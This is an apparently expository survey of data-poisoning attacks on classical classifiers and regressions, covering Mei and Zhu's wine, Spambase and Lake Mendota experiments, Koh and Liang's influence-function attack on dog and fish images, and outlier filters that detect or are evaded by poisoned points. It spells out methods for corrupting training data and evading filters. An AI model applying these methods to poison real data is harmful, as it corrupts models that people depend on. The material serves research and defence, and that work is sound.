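Costa and colleagues searched for provably optimal attacks on logistic regression, in which the attacker adds points to maximize the loss on the clean training data. None of their 128 runs, on eight data sets, proved an optimum within an hour. With their new formulation, the proven upper bound on the loss was 4.2% to 78.3% higher than the loss from the best attack they found. Local searches with five random starts took less than a second on average for seven of the data sets. An attacker can therefore find a damaging attack quickly, but a defender cannot tell from that attack how much worse the best one would be.

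### Wine and spam

For the SVM experiment, Mei and Zhu used 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured properties and a label of good or bad based on its quality score. The attacker wanted the model to judge wines by alcohol alone. To create a target, Mei and Zhu relabeled the wines by whether their alcohol content was above average and trained a separate SVM on those labels. The attacker then altered the wines' measured properties, keeping the original quality labels, until the model's weights matched those of the target SVM.

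The optimized attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a naive attack that moved each wine to the nearest point where the target model would classify it with no hinge loss. The optimized attack mainly changed the alcohol values so that they appeared to follow quality closely.

The logistic regression experiment used Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails whose 57 features include the percentages of particular words and characters. The word "credit" helps a filter recognize spam, and the attacker wanted the filter to ignore it. Mei and Zhu obtained the target weights by setting the word's frequency to zero in every email and retraining. That altered data set is itself an attack with an effort of 390. The gradient method reached the target weights with an effort of 232, about 41% less. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer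 helped to tell them apart. That is enough to bring the word's weight to zero, so it takes less effort than deleting the word everywhere.

Both comparisons show that optimization saves effort over a simple alternative, but the attacker had unusual freedom in them. The attacker could alter the features of every training example, whereas Koh and colleagues allow only a small fraction of poisoned data. The set 𝔻 also contained every table of real numbers, so the projection changed nothing and a word's percentage could fall below zero.

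Mei and Zhu judged success by the distance to the target weights and reported no test error. The Spambase target keeps the other weights close to their clean values, so overall accuracy might not drop enough to reveal the attack. Costa and colleagues also used Spambase but prioritized lowering accuracy. Their poisoning points made up 5% of the training data and lowered average test accuracy by 26 percentage points.

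### The ice on Lake Mendota

Mei and Zhu's last experiment is simple enough to work out by hand. It uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each of the 101 years from 1900 to 2000. Least squares fits a line with a slope of about −0.1 days per year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to hide this trend by changing the day counts. The paper gives the attacker's condition as a slope of at least zero in one place and at most zero in another, but hiding a decline requires the first.

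The figures that follow are arithmetic from the rounded slope, assuming equally spaced years. They would change in proportion if the exact slope were, say, −0.08 or −0.12. Write k for a year's distance from 1950, so that k runs from −50 to 50, and δₖ for the number of days the attacker adds to that year. The squares of k sum to 85,850, and the attack changes the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_k k\,\delta_k}{85{,}850}.$$

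To raise the slope from −0.1 to 0, the attacker needs Σ kδₖ = 8,585. Many sets of changes achieve this, and the effort measure determines which one the attacker prefers.

If effort is the sum of squared changes, doubling a change quadruples its effort, so the attacker spreads the changes over all years in proportion to their leverage. The solution is δₖ = 0.1k, which lowers the count for 1900 by 5 days and the count for 1925 by 2.5, leaves 1950 unchanged and raises the count for 2000 by 5 days.

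If effort is the sum of absolute changes, changing the value by one day takes the same effort in any year. The attacker therefore makes the whole change where it has the most leverage, at the end of the record, and adds 8,585/50 ≈ 172 days to the value for 2000. Mei and Zhu's computed attacks show the same two patterns, with a slight change to every point under squared effort and one large change to the last point under absolute effort.

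The table adds a measure that Mei and Zhu do not consider, based only on the largest single change. Under this measure, the attacker lowers the value for every year before 1950 by 3.4 days and raises the value for every year after it by the same amount.

| What the attacker minimizes | Years changed | Largest change (days) | Sum of absolute changes (days) | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
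| squared changes | 100 | 5 | 255 | 859 |
| absolute changes | 1 | 172 | 172 | about 29,500 |
| largest single change | 100 | 3.4 | 337 | about 1,130 |

All three attacks produce the same flat line, but some are much easier to spot than others. According to the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota*, ice cover since 1852 has lasted between 21 and 161 days, with an average of 102. A change of 5 days is small next to that variation. An entry raised by 172 days exceeds the 161-day maximum, whatever its true value was. Lowering the count for 1900 by 172 days would flatten the line equally well but leave a negative number of frozen days.

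The difference is just as large for a filter that looks at residuals. The squared-effort attack adds a straight line to the data. Least squares fits that line exactly, so the residuals don't change and no filter based on them can detect the attack. When only the year 2000 changes, the fitted line rises by about 7 days at that end, and the other 165 days are added to that year's residual.

The less visible attack requires far more access, because the attacker has to rewrite 100 of the 101 entries. A defender with an independent copy of the record could also find discrepancies in most years.

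### What Mei and Zhu suggest to defenders

Mei and Zhu propose using computed attacks to find the parts of a data set that an attacker would most likely change, then having human analysts check them. In the absolute-effort attack on the lake record, the altered entry is at the end of the series, so they recommend that analysts examine extreme items. For the other data sets, analysts could look for legitimate emails with too many mentions of "credit", or good wines with too much alcohol.

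This advice works when the defender correctly guesses the attacker's goal and how the attacker measures effort. Inspecting the end of the lake record would expose the 172-day change but probably miss the 5-day one. Zhu and colleagues later proposed using a model of the attacker to automate the search for suspicious data, but this would depend on the same guesses.

Mei and Zhu also considered robust learning, a group of methods that train a model to withstand altered test inputs. These methods assume that the training data are clean and prepare the model for the worst test data within a given distance of them. A poisoning attack violates that assumption. The methods would then start from the poisoned examples and guard against further changes around them, which Mei and Zhu expect would make the model "highly obtuse". They did not test this argument with an experiment, and they leave open how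 to connect robust learning with defenses against poisoning.

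## Koh and Liang (2017): influence functions as the attack gradient

Mei and Zhu demonstrated their derivative on data with at most 57 features. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the same derivative to photographs classified by a neural network. They mainly wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them. They used the influence function, a tool from statistics, and attacking training images was one of several uses they tried for it.

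### Origins in robust statistics

Robust statistics studies how far an estimate can go wrong when some of the data do not come from the assumed distribution. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative. Suppose that a share 1 − t of the data follows a distribution F and the remaining share t sits at a single point z. Call this mixture F_t. The influence function of an estimator T is then

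$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{t\to 0^+}\frac{T(F_t)-T(F)}{t}.$$

The influence function measures the effect of a tiny contamination at z on an estimator T, divided by the amount of contamination, t. If T is the mean and the data distribution F has mean μ, the contaminated mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tz, so the influence of z is z − μ. This grows without limit as z moves away from μ. The influence on the median does not, because a distant point shifts the median no more than a nearer one on the same side. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) explains that an estimator with bounded influence is robust in the sense that, to a first approximation, a small contamination can bias it only by a limited amount. Statisticians usually think of contamination as recording errors and odd observations, but a poisoning attacker chooses z to make the influence as large as possible.

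Jaeckel had described the same quantity in 1972 under the name "infinitesimal jackknife", according to *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). Cook and Weisberg later used it to find observations that strongly affected a regression. Koh and Liang note that most of this early work used small data sets, such as one with 24 observations and 10 parameters, where exact calculation was feasible.

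### Giving one training point more weight

Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on one training point z and R(θ) for the average training loss over all n points, including any regularization. Now give z a small extra weight t, so that training minimizes R(θ) + tℓ(z, θ). At the new minimum θ̂_t, the gradient must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_t)+t\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_t)=0.$$

If t is small, θ̂_t differs from the original parameters θ̂ by a small amount Δ. The first term is then approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R. Since θ̂ minimizes R, ∇R(θ̂) is zero and only HΔ remains. The second term is t∇ℓ(z, θ̂), apart from corrections of order t². Solving for Δ and dividing by t gives

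$$\frac{d\hat\theta_t}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss at a test point gives the effect on that test loss:

$$-\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang tested the Hessian's effect on influence estimates. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and compared the full formula with a version that left out H⁻¹. Pixel values are never negative, so the version without H⁻¹ rated every training image with the test image's label as helpful to the prediction. The full formula identified many of those images as harmful.

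Each point already has a weight of 1/n in R, so deleting it corresponds to t = −1/n. Koh and Liang compared the estimated effect of deletion with actual retraining for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated effect on one misclassified test image, the predicted and actual changes in that image's loss matched closely.

The estimate can be badly wrong for a point as extreme as the one in the invented example with twenty clean points. The table shows how much θ changes when the defender deletes the poisoning point (x, −1).

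| x | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.250 |
| 40.5 | 0.012 | 1.012 |

The estimate uses a Hessian that includes the poisoning point, but deleting the point also removes its share of the curvature. That share is x² out of 20 + x², which is small at x = 1 but nearly all of the curvature at x = 40.5, where the estimate is about 83 times too small. According to *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, the estimate should be accurate for one point among many, because deleting it usually changes the data very little, and less accurate for a fixed fraction of the data. The point at 40.5 is an exception because it changes the fit drastically on its own. This error matters when influence is used to estimate the effect of a deletion. It matters less for a gradient attack, which needs only the direction of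 the next small step and retrains the model afterward.

### Changing a point's features

Suppose the attacker changes a training point from z = (x, y) to z′ = (x + δ, y). This amounts to taking weight away from z and giving it to z′, so the previous formula applies twice, once with each sign. The full weight of the point is 1/n, and the parameters change by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

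For a small δ, the difference in brackets is the mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇_θℓ(z, θ̂) times δ. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x}=-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is Mei and Zhu's implicit derivative −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂f/∂D, with ∂f/∂θ equal to H. The factor 1/n appears because only one of the n terms in the training gradient f contains x. In the example, n is 21, H is (20 + x²)/21 and the mixed derivative is 1 + 2xθ. This gives dθ/dx = −(1 + 2xθ)/(20 + x²), as before.

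Multiplying by the test gradient gives the attack gradient. Koh and Liang omit the factor 1/n when they define this gradient and include it when they compute it, but the factor does not change the direction of a step. They state that for continuous data their attack is mathematically equivalent to those of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu.

The formula with the difference in brackets also covers changes that have no derivative, such as a different word or a flipped label. Flipping the label of one clean point at (1, 1) changes its gradient from 0 to 2. With twenty points and H = 1, the formula predicts that θ falls by 2/20, from 1 to 0.9. Retraining gives exactly this value, 18/20, because labels do not affect the curvature in least squares. Koh and Liang did not test attacks of this kind.

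### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. With n training examples, forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For a million parameters, the matrix would have a trillion entries.

The attacker needs only the vector s = H⁻¹v, where v = ∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂) is the test gradient, not the full inverse H⁻¹. Since s doesn't depend on the training point, the attacker can compute it once per test point and reuse it for every training point. Two methods find s by solving Hs = v using only products of H with a vector.

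The Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation can compute it for one training point in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without forming H. In logistic regression, for instance, a training point contributes p(1 − p)x(x·v), where p is the probability of the correct label, and computing this takes one inner product and one scaling.

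Conjugate gradients is an older method for solving large systems of equations. It finds s by minimizing ½sᵀHs − vᵀs in steps. Each step needs one product with the full Hessian, and therefore a pass through all n training points. In exact arithmetic it takes p steps to reach the solution, but an attacker can usually stop much earlier.

Koh and Liang also used a stochastic method by Agarwal and colleagues, which later work calls LiSSA. It starts with s = v and repeats

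$$s\leftarrow v+(I-H_i)\,s,$$

where H_i is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training point. If s settles on average, then s = v + s − Hs, and so Hs = v. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward the correct answer of 2. The curvature must not exceed 1, so the user may have to scale down the loss first. For the digit model, which had 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps. That makes 50,000 products, fewer than conjugate gradients needs for one pass through the 55,000 images.

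The method can still be slow. Each step closes a fraction of the remaining gap in each direction equal to the curvature in that direction, so a direction with a curvature of 0.001 needs thousands of steps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that accurate results often take thousands of iterations, and *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes inaccurate estimates to the random choice of training points. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), a poor solution of the linear system can make influence functions look less reliable than they are, although in deep networks the assumptions behind the formula also cause errors. For an attacker who retrains after every attack step, a poor solution only makes that step less effective.

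### Smoothing the hinge loss

The hinge loss of an SVM consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The Hessian therefore contains only the regularization term and no information about how close a training point is to the edge of the margin. When Koh and Liang used this Hessian to compute influence for a linear SVM on 1s and 7s, they greatly overestimated the effect of deleting a point.

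They solved the problem by replacing the hinge loss with a smooth curve,

$$\tau\log\!\Big(1+\exp\frac{1-y\,f(x)}{\tau}\Big),$$

which approaches the hinge loss as τ approaches zero. They used the curve only to compute influence and kept the weights that the SVM had learned with the real hinge loss. With τ = 0.001, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.95. It was still 0.91 with τ = 0.1.

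In the SVM with three clean points and one mislabeled copy, smoothing the hinge loss nearly removes an error in the influence formula's prediction. The two margin support vectors cancel the effect of moving the copy sideways. With the plain hinge loss, however, the Hessian for w is the identity matrix, so the formula wrongly predicts that the first component of w changes by the full distance moved. With τ = 0.001, each margin support vector adds 1/(4τ) = 250 to the horizontal curvature, which raises it from 1 to 501 and shrinks the predicted change to 1/501 of the distance. For an upward move, the formula gives the same correct prediction with either loss.

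The smoothed loss has very high curvature at the edge of the margin, so it approximates Biggio and colleagues' requirement that margin support vectors stay at that edge. Koh and colleagues also smooth the hinge loss in their indiscriminate attack, because without smoothing the gradient is a poor guide and the search easily gets stuck.

### Dogs and fish

For the attack, Koh and Liang used photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. They used 1,800 images for training, 900 of each animal, and 600 for testing. The classifier was Inception v3, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its top layer to separate dogs from fish and kept the other layers fixed. The fixed layers turn each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and training the top layer amounts to logistic regression on these features.

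This arrangement suits the influence formula because the training problem is convex, as the derivation assumes. The top layer is also small enough that inverting its Hessian directly would be feasible, since the Hessian has about four million entries. Computing a pixel's effect still requires differentiating through the whole network, because the pixel affects the top layer only through the features.

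The clean model classified 591 of the 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of these separately, altering a training image so that the retrained model would get that one test image wrong. In each of 100 iterations, they computed how every pixel of the training image affected the loss on the test image and moved each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that would increase the loss. They then projected the image back into a permitted set and retrained the top layer.

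The attack is therefore targeted. It is also clean-label, since a dog still looks like a dog and keeps its label. But the attacker has to alter images already in the training set, and *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that this would first require breaking into the system.

The permitted set contained the valid images with the same 8-bit representation as the original. This representation gives each color value one of 256 levels, so an altered value had to round to the same level as before. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019), which uses the same data, describes images of 299 × 299 pixels with values from −1 to 1. On that scale, each level is about 0.008 wide. A step of 0.02 overshoots the level, and the projection returns the value to the level's edge. The projection therefore determines how far each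 value can move. The attack is still strong because a color image of this size has 268,203 values, and a tiny harmful change in each can add up to a large change in the features.

If this limit is taken literally, saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round every value back to the original, so the attacker would have to change the values after the defender's software had decoded the file. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, instead describe Koh and Liang's limit as two levels out of 255. A change of that size could survive in a file saved without further compression.

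| Training images altered | Share of training set | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 590 of 591 |

Each test image had its own altered training set, so the 590 flipped predictions in the last row came from separate attacks, each of which altered ten training images. Koh and Liang also attacked several test images together, using 30 pictures of the first author's dog in various poses and maximizing the average loss over them. Altering a single training image flipped 16 of the 30 predictions.

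That training image was unusually well suited to the attack. It showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image, at 77% compared with 90% for the next lowest. Poorly fitted points have more influence on the parameters, so ambiguous and mislabeled images make effective poisoning points. The 30 test images also all showed the same animal, which probably made it easier to flip many of them together. The result does not show that one altered image could flip half of an unrelated set.

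### A direction in which the training images barely vary

Koh and Liang observed that the attack tends to move the training image in a direction along which the features of the training images vary little. The model then overfits in that direction and misclassifies the test image.

The inverse Hessian amplifies the gradient along directions in which most training images have almost no component. For logistic regression, the curvature along a direction u is the average of p(1 − p)(u·φ)² over the training images, where φ is an image's features, plus any regularization. Changing the weights along such a direction barely affects the loss on most images, so the curvature there is low. If the curvature is 100 times smaller, the same gradient moves the weights 100 times as far. The altered image has an unusually large component along u, so the model can fit it by giving that direction more weight.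 If the test image also has some component along u, the new weights can change its predicted class.

The dog and fish data have at least 248 such directions, because the features of 1,800 images can span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions. No training image has any component in these directions, so only regularization constrains the weights there. Koh and Liang expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows, though they did not test this.

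Shafahi and colleagues also attribute their success on this task to the top layer having more weights than the training set has images. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time and flipped every prediction, each time by adding one correctly labeled image to the training set. The weight vector turned by 23 degrees on average, but test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

Shafahi and colleagues' method changes an image until its features nearly match the target's, while keeping its pixels close to the original, and does not differentiate through training. The attacker needs to know the network but not the training data. The success rate remained 100% under the limit of two levels per pixel, so larger visible changes do not explain why it is higher than Koh and Liang's 57%. The comparison is not exact, because Shafahi and colleagues added an image to the training set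 instead of altering one already there, and trained the top layer with their own settings. Still, when only the top layer is retrained, an attacker evidently does not need the influence gradient to control one prediction.

### Distances in pixels and in features

The altered dog and fish images look the same as the originals to a person, unlike the altered digits of Biggio and colleagues. But a data sanitization filter can work on the same features as the top layer, where the changes are easier to see. Koh and Liang compared the size of the changes with the average distance between a training image and the center of its class. The changes were less than 1% of that distance when measured in pixels, but about as large as that distance when measured in features. They acknowledge that a defender might therefore detect the attack by examining the features.

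Whether a filter would catch such an image depends on how the filter measures distance. Suppose an image starts at the average distance from its class center and moves equally far at a right angle to the line between them. It ends up about 1.4 times as far from the center. A filter that discards distant points would remove it only if few clean images lie that far out. A filter that measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction should detect it more easily, because the attack favors directions with little variation. Koh and Liang did not run any filter or report how widely the clean distances vary, so their figures make detection plausible but do not demonstrate it.

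Filters have been effective on these features against indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise the average error. Steinhardt and colleagues tested filters that knew the true class centers, and the error stayed at or below 4% in every attack they tried, even with 30% poisoned data. But an attack on a particular image can succeed while the average error stays low, because flipping the prediction on one of the 600 test images raises the average by only 0.17 percentage points.

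The closest test of a filter against images that look clean is in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), which used the feature-matching attack of Shafahi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A filter that compared each image with its nearest neighbors in feature space removed 799 of 800 poisoning images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. A filter based on the L2 norm, which measures straight-line distance, found only about half of the poisoning images. The feature-matching attack places an image among the features of another class, where its label disagrees with those of its neighbors. Koh and Liang's attack does not have to do this, so a neighbor-based filter might catch fewer of its images.

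## Why unconstrained poisoning points are caught by outlier filters

The attack of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov moves a poisoning point to wherever it does the most damage, and its gradient does not depend on how typical the point looks. For a linear model, the most damaging place is usually far from the clean data, so an outlier filter can remove the point before training.

### Distant points pull harder

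An SVM's parameters are a weighted sum of its training points, to which reserve points contribute nothing. For an SVM without a bias, which predicts the sign of θ·x and minimizes the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², the sum is

$$\lambda\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{misfitted}} y_i x_i,$$

where N is the number of training points and the misfitted points are those inside the margin or on the wrong side. (Points exactly on the edge of the margin count with a weight between 0 and 1.)

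Each misfitted point therefore pulls θ in the direction yx with a strength proportional to its length ‖x‖, no matter how badly the model misfits it. This means a few points far from the origin can balance many ordinary ones. With three poisoning points for every 100 clean ones, an attacker could cancel the pull of 30 clean points of length 1 by giving each poisoning point a length of 10.

To reverse θ, the attacker needs yx to point against it. A poisoning point labeled +1 must therefore lie deep on the negative side of the boundary, while most clean points labeled +1 lie on the positive side. Moving the poisoning point farther out increases its pull on θ, but also its distance from those clean points. The pull stops growing only when the boundary has moved so far that the model fits the point. With squared error instead of hinge loss, the pull is the residual times x, so for fixed parameters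 it grows roughly with the square of the distance.

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) reports the same outward movement that Biggio and colleagues found, on the same two Gaussian classes. The classifier was a lasso, a linear model trained on squared error with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. The poisoning point again stopped only at the edge of the permitted box, far from the clean points with its label.

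The box, meaning the range of values allowed for each feature, is often arbitrary. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) points out that a pixel has a natural range but a word count in an email has no real upper limit. Widening the box makes an attack stronger but easier to detect.

### Five filters

An outlier filter gives every training point an anomaly score and discards points that score too high. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, chosen to cover a broad range of methods. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids (average points) of the two classes, and μ_y is the centroid of the point's labeled class.

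| Filter | Score of a point (x, y) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L2, or sphere | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | distance to the centroid of its class |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | distance from that centroid along the line between the two centroids |
| Loss | $\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)$ | how badly a model trained on all the data fits the point |
| SVD | $\lVert(I-VV^\top)x\rVert$ | distance from the few directions that contain most of the data |
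| k-NN | distance from x to its k-th nearest training point | how isolated the point is |

The L2 filter treats all directions alike. The slab filter uses only the direction that separates the classes, on the assumption that other directions matter less to a classifier. The loss filter also uses a single direction if the model is linear, but it learns that direction from the data.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which a data set has its largest components. The columns of V are the first few of these directions. Koh and colleagues kept just enough of them to capture 95% of the data's total squared length. Their k-NN filter uses k = 5 and ignores labels.

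An invented example shows how differently the five filters behave. Suppose the clean points labeled +1 densely fill the square with x₁ between 1 and 3, x₂ between −1 and 1, and x₃ = 0. The clean points labeled −1 fill its mirror image, with x₁ between −3 and −1. An SVM with weak regularization then learns f(x) = x₁. The table gives the scores of four extra points, all labeled +1, using centroids, a model and directions computed from the clean data alone.

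| Point labeled +1 | L2 | Slab | Loss | SVD | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest score of any clean point | 1.4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | near 0 |
| (−2, 0, 0) | 4 | 16 | 3 | 0 | near 0 |
| (−8, 0, 0) | 10 | 40 | 9 | 0 | about 5 |
| (2, 6, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 5 |
| (2, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | about 3 |

An unconstrained attack tends to produce points like the one at (−8, 0, 0), which four of the five filters flag. The SVD filter misses it because the point lies in the plane that contains the clean data. The point at (−2, 0, 0) is an ordinary negative example with the wrong label, so the two filters that ignore labels miss it.

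The last two points are unusual but harmless. The SVM already classifies them correctly and outside the margin, so they would not change the model, yet the L2 and k-NN filters would discard both.

The loss filter requires the defender to train the model on the poisoned data, which would change the loss scores. A distant point can then have a lower loss score than the clean points, as the point at x = 40.5 does in the example with twenty clean points.

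### The threshold and its cost

Koh and colleagues set each threshold so that the filter drops 5% of the points in each class. The filter therefore discards clean data even when there is no attack. For example, it removes 50 points from a clean dataset of 1,000.

Removing a fixed 5% of each class also limits how many poisoning points the filter can catch. Suppose 1,000 clean points are split evenly between two classes and the attacker adds 30 points (3%), all with the same label. That class now has 530 points, so the filter removes 26 or 27. Even if it ranked every poisoning point as more of an outlier than every clean one, three or four would remain.

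Paudice and colleagues avoid this limit by computing the threshold from a separate set of trusted points. They score the trusted points in each class, set the threshold at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of those scores, and discard any new point that scores above it. This filter can reject every poisoning point, however many there are.

Losing clean data did little harm in their tests. Without an attack, filtering changed a spam classifier's error from 11.2% to between 11.1% and 11.9%, depending on the detector and the cutoff. On handwritten digits, the error rose from 3.7% to between 3.8% and 4.9%. The harm could be greater where rare examples matter. Frederickson and colleagues warn that a strict filter will reject legitimate new data when the data change over time.

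### Testing the filters on spam and digits

Paudice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether filters catch unconstrained poisoning points. Their gradient attack assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the training data. It kept the features within their valid ranges but did not account for any filter.

The spam test used Spambase, with 54 features per email, each recording whether a word or character is present. The classifier trained on 200 emails and the outlier detectors on another 200. For the digit test, 1 against 7, each set contained 800 images. The table gives the average test error over ten random splits, with and without a filter. The filter measures a point's distance to the fifth-nearest trusted point of the same class and uses the 99th percentile as its cutoff.

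| Poisoning fraction | Spam, no filter | Spam, filter | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| 15% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 29.6% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

On spam, the filtered error is the same at every poisoning fraction, which suggests that the filter removed all or nearly all of the poisoning points. Every feature in the final emails was 0 or 1, so no single value could identify a poisoning point. But the Euclidean distance between two such emails is the square root of the number of features on which they differ, so a poisoning email can still stand out by combining words that real emails of its class do not.

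The digit results are more mixed. At a poisoning fraction of 20%, the filter undid about nine tenths of the damage, but at 5% it undid only half. Small fractions are more realistic, and Paudice and colleagues did not test the 3% that Koh and colleagues use as their limit. Paudice and colleagues also report error rates but not how many poisoning points each detector removed, so it is unclear whether some points got through or something else caused the remaining damage. The unfiltered digit errors also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points at the highest poisoning fraction.

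No detector was best on both data sets. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbors, gave the lowest error on spam but the highest on digits. Paudice and colleagues attribute the digits result to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 features. The simpler distance-based detectors did well on both data sets, and two of them only had to compare each new point with a random sample of 20 trusted points.

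The experiment's main weakness is its large trusted set. Paudice and colleagues propose that a defender check a small fraction of the data by hand, but in their tests the trusted set was as large as the training set. It was also labeled, since each class has its own detector. A defender with 800 trusted digits could train on them alone and expect an error of about 3.7%, well below the 7.0% error with the filter under the heaviest attack. Koh and colleagues make the same general point about large trusted sets. The results are good evidence that the poisoning points look anomalous, but weaker evidence that the defense is worth the effort.

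### Attack strength against detectability

Frederickson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with less data. They attacked a lasso on three data sets, covering spam, credit applications and US congressional votes. For each data set, they mixed two poisoning points with 40 clean ones and ranked all 42 by anomaly score. Three of their four detectors gave the two poisoning points the highest scores on every data set. With any of those three, a filter that dropped the top 5%, or two points, would have removed both poisoning points and no clean ones. But the sample is small, and a clean set of thousands would contain more unusual points that could score higher than the poisoning ones.

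They then changed the attack so that it also accounts for detection. If W is the damage that the attacker wants to maximize, the new objective is

$$W'(x)=W(x)-\varphi\,\Lambda(x),$$

where Λ measures how anomalous the poisoning point is and φ sets how much the attacker cares. In the version they tested, Λ is zero as long as the point stays within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbor, and infinite beyond that. The attack proceeds as before until it reaches this limit, and then stops. They also tried a smoother penalty based on the distance to the k-th neighbor, but the identity of that neighbor changes abruptly as the point moves, and the search often got stuck.

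When Frederickson and colleagues set the limit to 1, the poisoning points rarely had the highest anomaly scores. As they raised the limit, damage and anomaly scores generally rose together for all the data sets and detectors they tried.

One experiment used two Gaussian classes, 50 clean points and a single poisoning point. Without a filter, the point lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%, averaged over 50 runs. The defender's filter discarded any point farther than a set distance from its nearest neighbor.

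| Defender's limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| no filter | 87.8% |
| 5 | 93.9% |
| 3 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 94.1% |

A poisoning point passes the filter and does damage if the attacker's limit is below the defender's, but the filter removes it and the attack fails if the attacker's limit is higher. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's limit therefore has to choose between a low limit, which keeps the attack's effect small, and a higher one, which could have a larger effect but may have none.

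In this experiment, having a filter mattered more than how strict the limit was. Accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points between settings and was highest at the middle one, which hardly supports Frederickson and colleagues' conclusion that the defender did best with a strict limit.

An L2 filter of radius r limits a poisoning point's pull on an SVM, because the pull depends on the point's length, and a point that passes the filter has a length of at most ‖μ_y‖ + r. The attacker can no longer make up for having few points by moving them farther out. Frederickson and colleagues expect the same trade-off for other models that react little to small changes in their training data, but they tested only the lasso.

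### What Koh and colleagues measured

Koh and colleagues write that, without a projection, the points of a gradient attack would be "trivially detected" by their filters. They give this as a reason for adding the projection rather than as an experimental result. The gradient attack they ran moved its points back into the region that the L2 and slab filters accept, so its error rates do not show how unprojected points would have fared. The claim is plausible given the geometry and the two smaller studies, but neither study used the SVM attack of Biggio and colleagues or the full set of five filters.

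Koh and colleagues also state that no existing method they tested could evade their defenses. Their measurements are from the Enron spam data set, on which an SVM has an error of about 3% without poisoning. With 3% poisoning points, the older form of the gradient attack, including the projection, raised the error to no more than 10%. An improved version of an earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues raised it to 10.0% against the loss filter. The attacks that Koh and colleagues designed to pass all five filters raised it to as much as 24%.

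Evading the defenses here therefore means doing a lot of damage whichever filter the defender chooses. The older attacks did not meet this standard, but they still roughly tripled the number of misclassified emails. Both also took some filters into account, so their failure is weak evidence about attacks that ignore filters.

### Flipped labels

An attacker can avoid unusual features by taking real examples and giving them the wrong label, which is called a label-flip attack. Only the combination of features and label is then unusual. Whether an L2 or slab filter catches the flipped points depends on how far apart the classes are. In the invented example, the flipped point at (−2, 0, 0) stood out because the classes were far apart. If the classes overlapped, many flipped points would be no farther from their new centroid than clean points are.

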